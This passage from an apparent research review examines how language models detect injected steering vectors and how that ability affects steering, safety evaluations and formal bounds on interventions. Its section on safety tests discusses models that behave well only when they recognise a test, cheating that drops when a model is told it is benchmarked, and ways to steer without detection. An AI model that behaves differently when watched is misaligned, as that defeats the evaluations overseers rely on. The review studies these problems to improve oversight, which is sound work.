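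It is uncertain how wide a range of vectors the carriers respond to. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, gave the same model a blank grey image along with the question and injected vectors at layer 37 while it wrote its answer. The model reported 45% of 150 concept vectors and none of 150 random vectors of the same relative length. The circuit may therefore respond mainly to directions that already represent something in the model. However, strong random vectors did produce reports when added where the model was processing the image, so the position and strength of the injection also matter.

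The same study found that context can stop the model from reporting an injection. When the image was a photograph of an unrelated object, detection fell from 47% to 12%. When the model had to say whether a thought was injected before saying what it saw, it reported no injections. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then added a direction at layer 45 that separated states leading to "yes" from states leading to "no". With this direction, the model reported 80% of injections and correctly named the concept in 39% of trials, so the information was evidently available even when the model answered "no". Under the original order of questions, however, the same direction mostly caused false reports. The direction acts at the same layer as the main gate, but the experiment did not test whether it works through that gate.

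The circuit may also explain why Gemma 3 27B failed the three-answer test of Singh and colleagues, which included unusual prompts as well as injections. Suppressed gates would let the model detect that something is unusual but not identify the source. Checking whether unusual prompts also suppress the gates would test this explanation.

### The role of preference training

Gemma's base model reported a thought on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% without one, so its reports did not indicate whether a vector had been injected. Ablating single layers, including the MLP in layer 45, did not meaningfully change these reports. The main gate's inverted V was also much weaker in the base model. This finding is less certain than the ablation results because the researchers used a transcoder for the finished model on this one.

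To find out when the ability appears during training, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published copies from each stage. They subtracted the false positive rate from the detection rate, so zero means the model cannot tell trials with an injected vector from trials without one. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, the difference was −11.5 percentage points. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), it was +9.8.

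DPO uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse. If p is a reply's probability under the model in training and p₀ its probability under the starting model, training increases

[log p(better) − log p₀(better)] − [log p(worse) − log p₀(worse)].

The researchers then trained the supervised copy themselves on 5,000 such pairs, changing one ingredient at a time.

| Further training | Detection rate minus false positive rate (points) |
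|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| Another method that contrasts better and worse replies | +14.3 |
| Imitating the better replies | −13.5 |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" reversed | −21.8 |

The contrast between better and worse replies therefore seems to matter more than exposure to good ones. The subject of the data mattered little, since the model kept the ability when any one subject, such as safety or mathematics, was left out, and multilingual data alone gave +14.9 points. The model does not seem to need examples about its own internal states.

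It is unknown why training on general preferences has this effect. It might teach a model to answer "no" to odd questions about itself, but this would explain the effect only if the push towards "no" weakened when there is an injection, as the gates' push does. A constant push would lower the rate of reports both with and without an injection, and the base model shows no underlying difference between the two rates. DPO also doesn't fully explain the difference in Gemma. Applying it to Gemma's base model produced a difference of only +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for the model that Google released.

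Training models to refuse requests also appears to make them deny injections that they would otherwise report.

### A trained vector that increases detection

The gates' default "no" suggests that Gemma could report more injections than it does. To test this, Macar and colleagues trained a single bias vector, which they added to the MLP output of one layer on every trial. The training target was "yes" and the concept's name after an injection, and "no" otherwise. They trained the vector on 400 concepts and tested it on the other 100. At layer 29, it raised detection by 75 percentage points and the share of trials with both detection and correct identification by 55 points, still with no false positives.

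The bias vector improved detection even for injections at layers after the one where it was added. Because the vector is the same on every trial, the information about which trials contain an injection must come from the rest of the network. This is good evidence that ordinary prompting reveals only part of what the model can detect.

The bias vector may do more than strengthen the original circuit. With the vector in place, the main gate was already suppressed, and features in layers 58 to 61 accounted for more of the injected concept's effect on the answer. The vector also generally pushed the answer towards "yes", which could offset the gates.

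The vector did not improve the model's self-knowledge in general. When Macar and colleagues gave it questions with hints that changed its answers, the vector reduced how often the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint, from 37.5% to 21.5% of cases on one test and from 44.6% to 19.4% on a harder one. With the vector, the model also recognised only 16% of replies that someone else had written for it, down from 36%. Its answers were about half as long, and the researchers suggest that the vector makes the model more assertive. A developer who used such a vector to monitor for injections would also change the behaviour they wanted to monitor.

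### Attention heads that report where a vector is

Attention seems to play a small part in Gemma 3 27B's reports, but it plays a large part in a different task. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave three smaller models a list of ten labelled words and injected a vector into one of the words or into none. The model had to answer with the word's label or "none", and the researchers read its choice from the logits for the first token of the answer. On average across six kinds of label, Qwen3-4B found the right word 54% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 44% and Gemma 3 12B 66%. These figures are for concepts the researchers had preselected because the models located them well.

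The researchers found two groups of attention heads that affect the answer. One group, the gate heads, is in the middle layers and influences whether the model reports any position. They selected 32 of these heads in each model, about 3% to 4% of all heads, by searching for the combination that changed the answer most. They then swapped the heads' outputs at the last token of the prompt between runs with and without an injection.

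| Model | "None" despite an injection | Same, with gate heads reset | Position reported without an injection | Same, with gate heads' outputs from an injected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38% | 82% | 11% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 61% | 37% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24% | 81% | 12% | 63% |

In a later layer, one or two router heads help select the position. To separate their role from that of the gate heads, Zou and colleagues gave the router heads the outputs they had produced when word A was injected, and the gate heads the outputs they had produced when word B was injected. The models named word A in 38% to 40% of trials and word B in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads had their ordinary outputs instead, the models mostly answered "none", even though the router heads' outputs still encoded the position.

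Gate heads and gate features are different despite the shared name. The gate features in Gemma 3 27B make the model answer "no" unless an injection suppresses them, while gate heads carry a signal that leads the model to report a position.

The difference in task probably explains much of the disagreement about attention. Zou and colleagues injected the vector into a single earlier word, in one of the first layers. Only attention can move information from that word to the place where the answer begins, so the answer had to depend on some attention heads. In Macar and colleagues' experiment, as in Lindsey's, the vector is also present where the model answers, so an MLP there can respond to it directly.

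*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. The researchers trained small models to report the activation of one neuron at an earlier token, including values they had set themselves. Some of the heads that carried the answer hardly attended to that token unless the value was extreme. Several responded to extremes in both directions, so their attention follows a U-shape that mirrors the inverted V of Gemma's gate. When the disturbance is at another token, heads can evidently do work that MLP features do in Gemma 3 27B. However, these models were specially trained for the task, so they don't show what models without that training do.

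The methods also differ. Macar and colleagues tested whether each head's output helped a simple classifier separate well-detected concepts from poorly detected ones, a test that a head carrying the same signal for every concept would fail. They also removed whole attention layers, but only one at a time. The gate heads in the localisation task are spread over four to eight layers, and when Zou and colleagues replaced heads one by one, the router heads stood out and most others had almost no effect. Testing one head or layer at a time could therefore have missed a similar group of heads in Gemma 3 27B.

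Macar and colleagues' results do not rule out such a group of heads, since attention layers 39 and 61 contributed for several concepts when they traced the injection's influence on the answer. Zou and colleagues did not study MLPs, so gate features may also exist in their models. Searching for a combination of heads in Gemma 3 27B, with the vector present at the answer, would show how much of the difference between the two findings comes from the task.

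### Noticing a vector without opposing it

Everything known about the gates concerns how Gemma answers when asked whether it detects a thought. Suppressing the gates makes Gemma more likely to say yes, but does not necessarily weaken the vector or its influence on the rest of the reply.

An injected vector can push the model towards a concept even when the model denies detecting anything. Resetting the gates removed about three-quarters of the model's reports of detection. But when the model was then given the start of a reply that already claimed detection, it still named the right concept 46% of the time, compared with 58% before the reset.

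Detecting a vector might instead help the network counteract it, but this has not been tested in Gemma. One could track how an injected vector fades in Gemma, as Hahami and colleagues did in Llama-3.1-8B, once with the gates free to change and once with them held at their ordinary activations. This would show whether the vector's suppression of the gates contributes to the fading. The same comparison during an ordinary task would show whether that suppression helps a steered model return to its topic, though the gates may be inactive from the start because nobody asks about injected thoughts in such a task.

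## Models trained to detect steering, and whether they resist it

Nobody has shown that Gemma 3 27B resists the steering vectors it reports. Because it misses most injected vectors, a model that detects nearly all of them would better test whether detection leads to resistance. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained seven open models to report steering vectors, then steered some of the models towards wrong answers and harmful replies. The best model detected over 95% of vectors for concepts it was not trained on. Still, steering produced the unwanted answers more often in the trained models than in the originals.

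### Why a model should be able to learn detection

A steering vector is hard to detect if it resembles the ordinary variation between prompts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa express this as a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

Here v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the residual stream normally varies in each direction. The formula assumes that this variation follows a normal distribution of the same shape for every prompt. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to steering in directions where the stream normally varies little.

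Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. The ratio per unit of strength is √(4/100) = 0.2 for the vector (2, 0) and √(4/1) = 2 for (0, 2), so the second vector stands out ten times as much even though both are the same length.

The best detector for a known vector computes

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ),

where h′ is the observed stream and μ the stream expected for that prompt. It reports an injection when s exceeds a threshold. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, it would detect the two vectors at these rates:

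| Strength α | SNR of (2, 0) | Detected | SNR of (0, 2) | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1% | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2% | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3% | 4 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 6% | 8 | nearly 100% |

Detection in the trained version of Gemma 2 9B rose just as steeply, from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. This only weakly supports the formula, because almost any detector does better with stronger vectors.

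The formula also predicts that a detector tuned to one direction will miss others. In the example, a detector for (0, 2) uses only the second dimension, so a push of any strength along the first dimension leaves s unchanged.

This argument assumes an ideal observer that already knows v and μ. A language model has to learn a substitute for both, so only an experiment can show whether training is enough.

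### Training on 500 concepts

Fonseca Rivera and Africa made a vector for each of 500 concepts by taking the activation for the concept and subtracting the average activation for 152 everyday words, such as "table" and "lamp". They added each vector at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the network, at strengths from 0.5 to 16. They trained the models with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

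In half of the detection examples, the model had to report the injection and name the concept. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The remaining quarter was split equally between random vectors and clean prompts, and the correct reply to both was that there was no injection. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the models' general abilities.

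They then tested 121 new concepts, including abstract nouns, chess notation and words in 13 languages.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct concept named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
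| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model reported an injection in the 125 clean trials, but with so few trials, the true false positive rate could be 2% or more. In a separate comparison of token positions, Gemma 2 9B had a 5% false positive rate at the same layer and position as in the main test.

The low detection rates also depend on the test. Llama 3 8B scored 43% in the main test but 88% at the same depth in a comparison of layers. *Training Models to Detect Activation Steering*, Fonseca Rivera's post about the first version of the work, reports a 95% detection rate for DeepSeek 7B, compared with 50% in the revised paper. The revised test covers a wider range of concepts, which may explain part of the difference. So it is too early to conclude that some model families are poor at learning detection.

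### A detector for certain directions

The training taught Gemma 2 9B to detect particular directions, as the formula predicts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed vectors for the same concepts with other methods and scaled them to equal length. Five methods, such as training a linear classifier to recognise the concept, gave vectors with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.94 to the original ones, and the model detected 64% to 96% of these. Three others, including principal component analysis (which finds the direction in which activations vary most), gave vectors with similarities of 0.24 to 0.29, and the model detected only 1% to 9% of them.

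The researchers place the boundary at a similarity of about 0.6, but none of their methods gave a value between 0.29 and 0.70, so detection could fail anywhere in that range, suddenly or gradually.

The model also correctly rejected 94% of random vectors, but its training had included random vectors with "no injection" as the right answer, which penalised any general sensitivity to anomalies. Its failures on principal components are better evidence, because it had no training examples of those.

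Someone who wanted to steer such a model unnoticed could choose a vector unlike those it was trained on. But the transfer test measured only detection, so it doesn't show whether the undetected vectors would still change the model's behaviour as intended.

Text in the prompt could also mislead the detector. When the prompt named the wrong concept as the one being injected, Gemma 2 9B still correctly identified the injected concept 89% of the time. When the context discussed a different concept at length, the figure fell to 70%.

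### Steering towards wrong answers and harmful replies

To test resistance, Fonseca Rivera and Africa paired the correct answer to each of 150 factual questions with a plausible wrong one. They steered five of the models towards the wrong answers at six strengths from 4 to 32. A trial counted as a steering success if the model gave the targeted wrong answer.

| Model | Success in the trained model | Success in the original model | Increase (points) |
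|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 39.6% | 14.1% | 25.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 34.8% | 21.2% | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 45.6% | 33.0% | 12.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.6% | 33.0% | 9.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.6% | 24.2% | 4.3 |

They also gave 100 harmful requests to the original and trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B while steering both towards compliance. At the highest steering strength, the original model complied with 19% of the requests and the trained model with 55%. At each of the four strengths tested, the trained model's compliance rate was 32 to 36 percentage points higher.

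Most of that gap existed before steering. Without a vector, the original model complied with 1% of the requests and the trained model with 23%, so detection training had already made the model less safe. The strongest steering added 18 points to the original model's rate and 32 to the trained model's, but the original model's odds of complying rose more, about 23-fold compared with 4-fold. The 23-fold figure is very uncertain because it starts from a single harmful reply in 100. Even so, the experiment doesn't show that the trained model is more sensitive to the vector itself.

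### Why detection did not help

Fonseca Rivera and Africa offer two explanations. The network may compute its report separately from its answer, so the signal behind "I detect an injected thought" never reaches the parts that choose the answer. Or fine-tuning itself may have damaged the models.

If the model's report of steering had no influence on its answer, that could explain why detection didn't reduce the effect of steering. But steering should then have succeeded equally often on the trained and original models, and it succeeded more often on the trained ones. Something else about the training must have caused the increase.

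There is good evidence that the training did damage. Gemma 2 9B, which had the largest increase in steering success, also lost the most general ability. Its score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on a broad knowledge test and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school mathematics. A model that favours the right answer less strongly should be easier to steer towards a wrong one. The increase in steering success was only loosely related to how well the models detected steering, since Qwen 2.5 7B detected about twice as many vectors as Llama 3 8B but had a smaller increase.

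Fluency probably contributed too. At strength 32, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent. A garbled reply can't count as the targeted wrong answer, so it lowers the success rate even if the model isn't resisting. Suppose each model gave 100 replies, and the targeted wrong answer appeared in 20 of the original model's 45 coherent replies and 40 of the trained model's 100. The success rate would double from 20% to 40%, but the rate among coherent replies would fall from 44% to 40%.

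The training may also have strengthened the link that steering relies on, because it rewarded the model for saying "London" when a vector for "London" was injected. When the researchers later steered the model towards "London" as a wrong answer, the same link could have helped produce that answer. Training a model to report injections without naming the concept would test this.

Two simple experiments could separate the effect of learning to detect steering from that of the general damage. The first is to train a copy on the same prompts and vectors, but with the "yes" and "no" answers assigned at random. If steering succeeded as often in that copy, learning to detect would not be the cause of the increase in steering success. The second is to steer the model with a weakened adapter, which would show how much of the increase goes away with the damage. With the adapter at 70% strength, Gemma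 2 9B still detected 77% of injections and recovered most of its lost ability (67.0% and 66.5% on the two tests).

### Rotation towards a shared direction

To find out how the trained Gemma 2 9B produces its reports, Fonseca Rivera and Africa tracked the perturbation, which is the change an injection makes to the residual stream. They injected vectors for many training concepts at layer 28 and averaged the resulting perturbations at layer 41, the last layer. They call this average the detection direction. For 18 new concepts, the perturbation's cosine similarity to this direction rose gradually from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41.

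Some convergence was inevitable, because the model begins its report in much the same way for every concept. The researchers therefore also tested whether one formula could predict the final perturbation from the injected vector:

predicted perturbation = Av + b.

They fitted the matrix A and the vector b on 140 concepts. On 28 others, the predicted and actual perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.85. Only rescaling v gave 0.44, so the layers in between change the vector's direction as well as its length. Using only a constant b gave 0.31, which is hard to reconcile with the first measurement. If the perturbations end up as close to one shared direction as that measurement suggests, a constant pointing in that direction should score about 0.75.

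For the causal test, the researchers left out the original injection and added the predicted perturbation directly at layer 41.

| Intervention | Probability of a detection report |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.35 |
| Vector at layer 28, as usual | 0.502 |
| Predicted perturbation at layer 41 | 0.503 |
| Original vector at layer 41 | 0.326 |
| Random vector at layer 41 | 0.309 |

The rotated perturbation, unlike the original vector, therefore reproduces the usual effect. But an intervention at the last layer almost writes the answer directly. When the researchers read the predicted perturbation for "anger" with the logit lens, it strongly promoted "Yes" and suppressed "No". The test confirms what reaches the output, but doesn't show how layers 29 to 40 produce it.

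Detection seems to be spread across those layers. Ablating the five most influential attention heads in any one layer changed detection by less than 3%. Freezing attention in all the layers after the injection lowered the probability of a report for "anger" from 0.723 to 0.393, close to the level without an injection. The researchers note that the small effect of removing a few heads is consistent with self-repair, so the heads may matter more than their ablation suggests.

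The original Gemma also transforms injected vectors predictably, but towards a direction that does not trigger a report in the trained model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have redirected an existing process.

The rotation also fits the idea that the model's report of steering is separate from its answer. The final perturbation has a similarity of 0.44 to the original vector, so a substantial part of the vector's direction remains. The model can therefore gain a signal for its report without losing the part that steers its answer. A more direct test would be to remove the detection direction while the model answers a factual question. If steering succeeded just as often, the signal would have no influence on the answer.

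### Training for resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest rewarding models for answering correctly while steered, rather than for reporting the steering. In their forum post *Steering Awareness* (2026), they say they had difficulty keeping models fluent when they trained them this way, because steering during training affects the behaviour a model learns. They leave open what kind of training would work, but don't expect more advanced models to have the same weakness.

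The experiments on preventative steering suggest that a model trained under a constant vector may learn a fixed offset that counteracts it. The offset would resist only that vector, and it would distort the model's ordinary behaviour. Training on the same questions with and without steering might prevent this, because a fixed offset would spoil the unsteered answers. The examples would also need many different vectors, or the model might learn to correct only a few directions, just as the trained detectors recognise only some. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on written self-corrections made it restart more often, but each restart was no more likely to help.

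### Steering in safety tests

Detectable steering is a problem for safety tests that depend on the model not noticing it. Researchers use steering to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass and then misbehave in use, so they steer it away from that recognition and check whether its behaviour gets worse. Hua and colleagues (2025) used this approach. Abdelnabi and Salem steered open reasoning models both towards and away from test awareness in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025).

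Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes such a test with 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. Without steering, the model never misbehaved, and in over 80% of the scenarios it wrote that it might be in a test. Steering against various representations of evaluation awareness made these remarks less common, and the model misbehaved in 0% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the vector. Steering with ten random latents from a sparse autoencoder caused no misbehaviour. In another set of scenarios, about financial crimes, the model never misbehaved even with steering. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounts for part of the model's good behaviour, but acknowledged that steering might instead have weakened its reasoning in some cases.

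Anthropic steered an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with three vectors, for awareness of being tested, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed, according to an April 2026 system card. It used roughly the highest strength that did not noticeably disrupt the model's replies. The steered model cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited.

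If a model detects steering during a test, the test may underestimate how badly the model behaves when it believes it is in ordinary use. Ordinary users can't add vectors to Claude's activations, so detecting one would be a sign that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks nobody is testing it, but detects the steering half the time and then behaves well. The test would measure a misbehavior rate of 5%.

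Anthropic reports no case of this in its accounts of the two experiments. However, it doesn't describe asking the models about the steering, and a model's internals can contain evidence of an injection even when the model denies it. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't detect the steering.

Random controls don't fully remove this concern. They show what steering of a given strength does in general, but a model may detect meaningful vectors and miss random ones, as the trained Gemma did. Anthropic partly addressed this for Mythos Preview by using control vectors built from contrasts between ordinary sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Even so, a model might detect some meaningful vectors more easily than others. Asking the model about injections under both the test vectors and the controls would show whether it reports them equally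 often.

Recent models give more reason to check whether models that detect steering resist it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark. In the one environment reported here, its rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result tentative. The model was told in writing, so the result doesn't show that detecting a steering vector would have the same effect.

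Anthropic's audits found signs in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. Steering could help measure that effect, but only if the vector doesn't give the model another clue that it is being tested.

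One response is to look for steering that works without being detected. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* (2026) searches for it across layers and strengths in Gemma 3 27B. With the "silk" vector, one setting averaged 48% for the concept's presence in open-ended replies, and the model never reported the concept. With the "garlic" vector, almost every setting that scored above 30% also had a detection rate above 90%. The best setting for one vector may therefore be useless for another.

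However, the search tested whether the model could name the right concept after being given the start of a reply that already claimed to detect a thought. It therefore didn't measure detection itself. A score of zero for "silk" means the model couldn't name it, but the model might still have detected something unusual, which could be enough to make it suspicious in a safety test.

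## What compensation and detection do to bounds on an intervention's effect

A developer who steers a deployed model never sees most of the prompts the model will receive, so any guarantee about the steering has to rest on tests with other prompts or on a proof about the network. Compensation weakens both because it makes the steering's effect vary between prompts. A model that detects the intervention could also act on that information.

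### Stating the bounds

Let X be the set of prompts that the promise covers and S the range of strengths. For a prompt x and a strength α, let T(x, α) be the total effect on what the developer wants to change, such as the fall in a logit. Let V(x, α) be the size of the change in something that should stay the same. A lower bound L and an upper bound U hold if

T(x, α) ≥ L and V(x, α) ≤ U for every x in X and every α in S.

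The best possible L is the smallest value of T, and the best possible U is the largest value of V.

Developers can't test every prompt, so they can usually show only that a bound holds for almost all of them. If a developer draws 300 prompts at random from real traffic and all of them meet the bound, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of such prompts break it. A failure rate of 1% would have produced at least one failure in 300 prompts about 95% of the time.

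Cheng and colleagues derive guarantees of this kind for controllability. For a single starting prompt, they divide the possible outputs into N bins and sample m inputs. If

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the sample has found every bin that a share p or more of the inputs reach. With ten bins for a formality score and δ and p both at 0.05, this takes 104 samples. Repeating the procedure for many starting prompts shows which outputs nearly all of them can reach. The method treats the model as a black box, so compensation doesn't invalidate it. But the guarantee holds only for the chosen distribution of starting prompts, the chosen inputs and the chosen way of scoring outputs, and Cheng and colleagues warn that it does not transfer to others.

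### Why an average recovery gives no lower bound

Suppose a component contributes d(x) to a logit and the rest of the network restores a share r(x) of it after an ablation. The logit then falls by

T(x) = (1 − r(x)) × d(x).

The lower bound depends on the largest r(x), which can't be worked out from the average. In Chinchilla 7B, about 70% of the lost logits returned on average at middle layers. The table shows three ways r(x) could average 70% when the component contributes 2.0 logits on every prompt.

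| Recovery on individual prompts | Fall in the logit | Best lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on all | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100% on seven in ten, 0% on the rest | 0 or 2.0 | 0 |
| 120% on half, 20% on the other half | −0.4 or 1.6 | −0.4 |

The measurements on single heads are closer to the last row than the first, because repair varied widely and removing a head sometimes raised the logit. On those prompts, the ablation does the opposite of what the engineer wanted, so there is no positive lower bound on the intended effect.

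An intervention's effect can vary for reasons other than compensation. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that steering's effectiveness differs between concepts, prompt templates, datasets and layers, and can fall when the prompts change in ordinary ways. A weak effect on one prompt is therefore not by itself evidence of compensation, since the vector may point in a direction that means little on that prompt.

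*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* proposes predicting a vector's reliability from the activations used to build it, for example by checking whether the individual contrast pairs point the same way as their average. This could help a developer discard poor vectors early. But it would only predict overall performance, and a lower bound on the vector's effect depends on the worst prompt.

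### What a linear response would allow

Compensation would be much easier to bound if later components responded linearly, as Ahmad and colleagues found for many neurons. Suppose a neuron contributes −0.6 logits in the intact model (λ = +1) and +0.2 when the core's signal is swapped (λ = −1). The line through these points is −0.2 − 0.4λ, so halving the signal (λ = 0.5) should bring the contribution to −0.4. Because a line's highest and lowest values are at its ends, the two measurements would also bound the neuron's response at every λ between −1 and +1.

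The real responses are only approximately linear. The median prediction error was 9% of a neuron's range, so half of the errors were larger, but a guarantee needs a limit on the largest error. Strong steering also falls outside the tested range, and the responses flatten beyond it.

A slope measured in one model is also weak evidence about other models. Over the full range of doses, one Llama counterweight's contribution rose from −0.10 to +0.25 logits, while a Qwen counterweight's rose from −5.7 to +8.7. Ahmad and colleagues also tested only one-token answers.

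Adding up the contributions of several neurons can give the wrong total even if each response is exactly linear. Suppose neuron A adds 0.6 to a logit directly and makes neuron B add another 0.4, while B adds 0.2 for other reasons. Removing A lowers the logit by 1.0 and removing B lowers it by 0.6, for a sum of 1.6. Removing both lowers it by only 1.2, because the 0.4 that passes from A through B is counted in both measurements.

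The error can also go in the opposite direction. Changing two core neurons together produced more compensation than the sum of the responses to changing each separately. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to the signal that the second neuron still carries when only the first is changed.

### How far a perturbation can grow

An upper bound has to limit what later layers make of an intervention. If δ is a small change to the residual stream and J is the next layer's Jacobian, the layer adds Jδ and the change becomes (I + J)δ, where I is the identity matrix. After n layers it is approximately

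(I + J(n)) × … × (I + J(2)) × (I + J(1)) × δ.

Suppose a developer knows only that no layer can lengthen a change by more than a factor of 1.5. Over 20 layers, the change could then grow by a factor of up to 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. It would grow that much only if, at every layer, it pointed in the direction that the layer stretches most.

Measured perturbations often shrink as they pass through later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an injected vector faded over the layers after the injection. In one of the layers that Patrawala and colleagues examined, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues of the symmetrised Jacobian were negative, so the layer counteracts changes along most directions. If every layer reduced a change to 90% of its length, about 12% would remain after 20 layers.

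Negative eigenvalues don't guarantee shrinkage, however. The squared length of the change after one layer is

|(I + J)δ|² = |δ|² + 2(δ · Jδ) + |Jδ|².

The eigenvalues determine the middle term. The last term always adds length, and it includes anything that a layer opposing δ also writes in other directions. For a change of length 1 along a direction with eigenvalue −0.2, the squared length becomes 1 − 0.4 + |Jδ|², which is less than 1 only if the layer's whole response is shorter than about 0.63. A change may also grow along the directions of the roughly 1,000 remaining eigenvalues. Each Jacobian describes small changes on one prompt, so it can't give a bound for all prompts.

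### Certified limits

A Lipschitz bound is the usual way to limit an intervention's effect across all inputs. A function has Lipschitz bound K if changing its input by a length s never changes its output by more than K × s. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound for the whole network. But standard attention has no finite bound that holds for every input, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. Some redesigned versions of attention have a finite bound, but it can grow with the length of the text.

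Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested how such a guarantee affects a model's accuracy. They changed the attention and residual connections and limited the size of the weights throughout training. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 correctly predicted 21% of tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they loosened the limits enough to match the ordinary model's accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

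A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to rule anything out, but the model's activations stayed small in practice. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. The bound is so loose because it assumes that every layer's worst case happens at once. Researchers use loose estimates like this one because computing a network's exact worst case is too hard in practice.

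Useful certificates exist for narrower problems. *WARP* (2026) repairs transformers that classify text, then certifies how far an internal representation can move without changing the predicted label. If the correct label leads by at least γ on every repaired example and L bounds how fast that lead can change, the certified distance is at least γ/(2L). With γ = 1 and L = 5, any change shorter than 0.1 leaves the predicted label the same. This is a true upper bound on the effect of an internal intervention, but it applies only to label choices near the repaired examples.

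*LipNeXt* (2026) extends certified robustness to image classifiers with over a billion parameters, so size alone is not the obstacle to certifying language models. It uses other design ideas from the transformer era but leaves out attention, because there is no straightforward way to control attention's Lipschitz constant.

### From one token to a whole reply

Even a tight bound on one token leaves a lot of room for change over a long reply. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, in units called nats. Let P be the distribution of replies with steering and Q the distribution without it. The chain rule gives

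KL(P, Q) = sum over tokens of the average KL between the two next-token distributions,

where the average is over text that the steered model has written so far. If no token contributes more than 0.001 nats, a reply of 500 tokens can differ by at most 0.5 nats.

KL divergence is easier to interpret when converted to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, such as "the reply contains a working exploit". By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2). A limit of 0.001 nats per token allows 0.5 nats over 500 tokens, which gives a bound of 0.5, so the probability of an exploit could still rise by as much as 50 percentage points. Limiting the rise to 5 points over the same 500 tokens requires about 0.00001 nats per token.

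These limits are strict compared with ordinary steering. If no logit changes by more than ε, the KL divergence for that token is at most ε²/2. A limit of 0.001 nats therefore allows every logit to change by about 0.045, and a limit of 0.00001 nats by about 0.0045. Steering vectors often change logits by 1 or more.

The per-token limit has to hold on the text that the steered model produces. If steering leads a reply into a digression about body positions, later tokens depend on that digression, and tests on the unsteered model's replies would rarely include one. Later recovery doesn't reduce the total divergence, because no token's contribution can be negative. When Llama-3.3-70B returns to the question, its final answer may be nearly normal, but the digression still counts as a change to the reply. A developer who cares only about the final answer can instead measure the divergence between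 the distributions of final answers, which can't exceed that of the full replies and may be much smaller.

### A report of an injection is a side effect

Total variation also limits how well a model can report an intervention. Take one prompt, and let R be the set of all replies that report an injection. The detection rate is P(R), the probability of such a reply with steering, and the false positive rate is Q(R), the probability without it. Total variation is the largest difference for any set of replies, and R is one such set. Therefore

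detection rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance between P and Q.

Gemma 3 27B reported 38% of injected concepts and gave no false positives in the main experiment. If these rates are accurate, the distributions of steered and unsteered replies to the experiment's prompt differed by at least 0.38 in total variation, averaged over concepts. By Pinsker's inequality, the average KL divergence between them was at least 2 × 0.38², or about 0.29 nats.

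So a report of an injection counts as a change in the output. If a developer promises that steering changes no event's probability by more than 5 percentage points, the detection rate can't exceed the false positive rate by more than 5 points on any prompt the promise covers. The same limit applies to a reader who tries to tell from the reply whether the model was steered.

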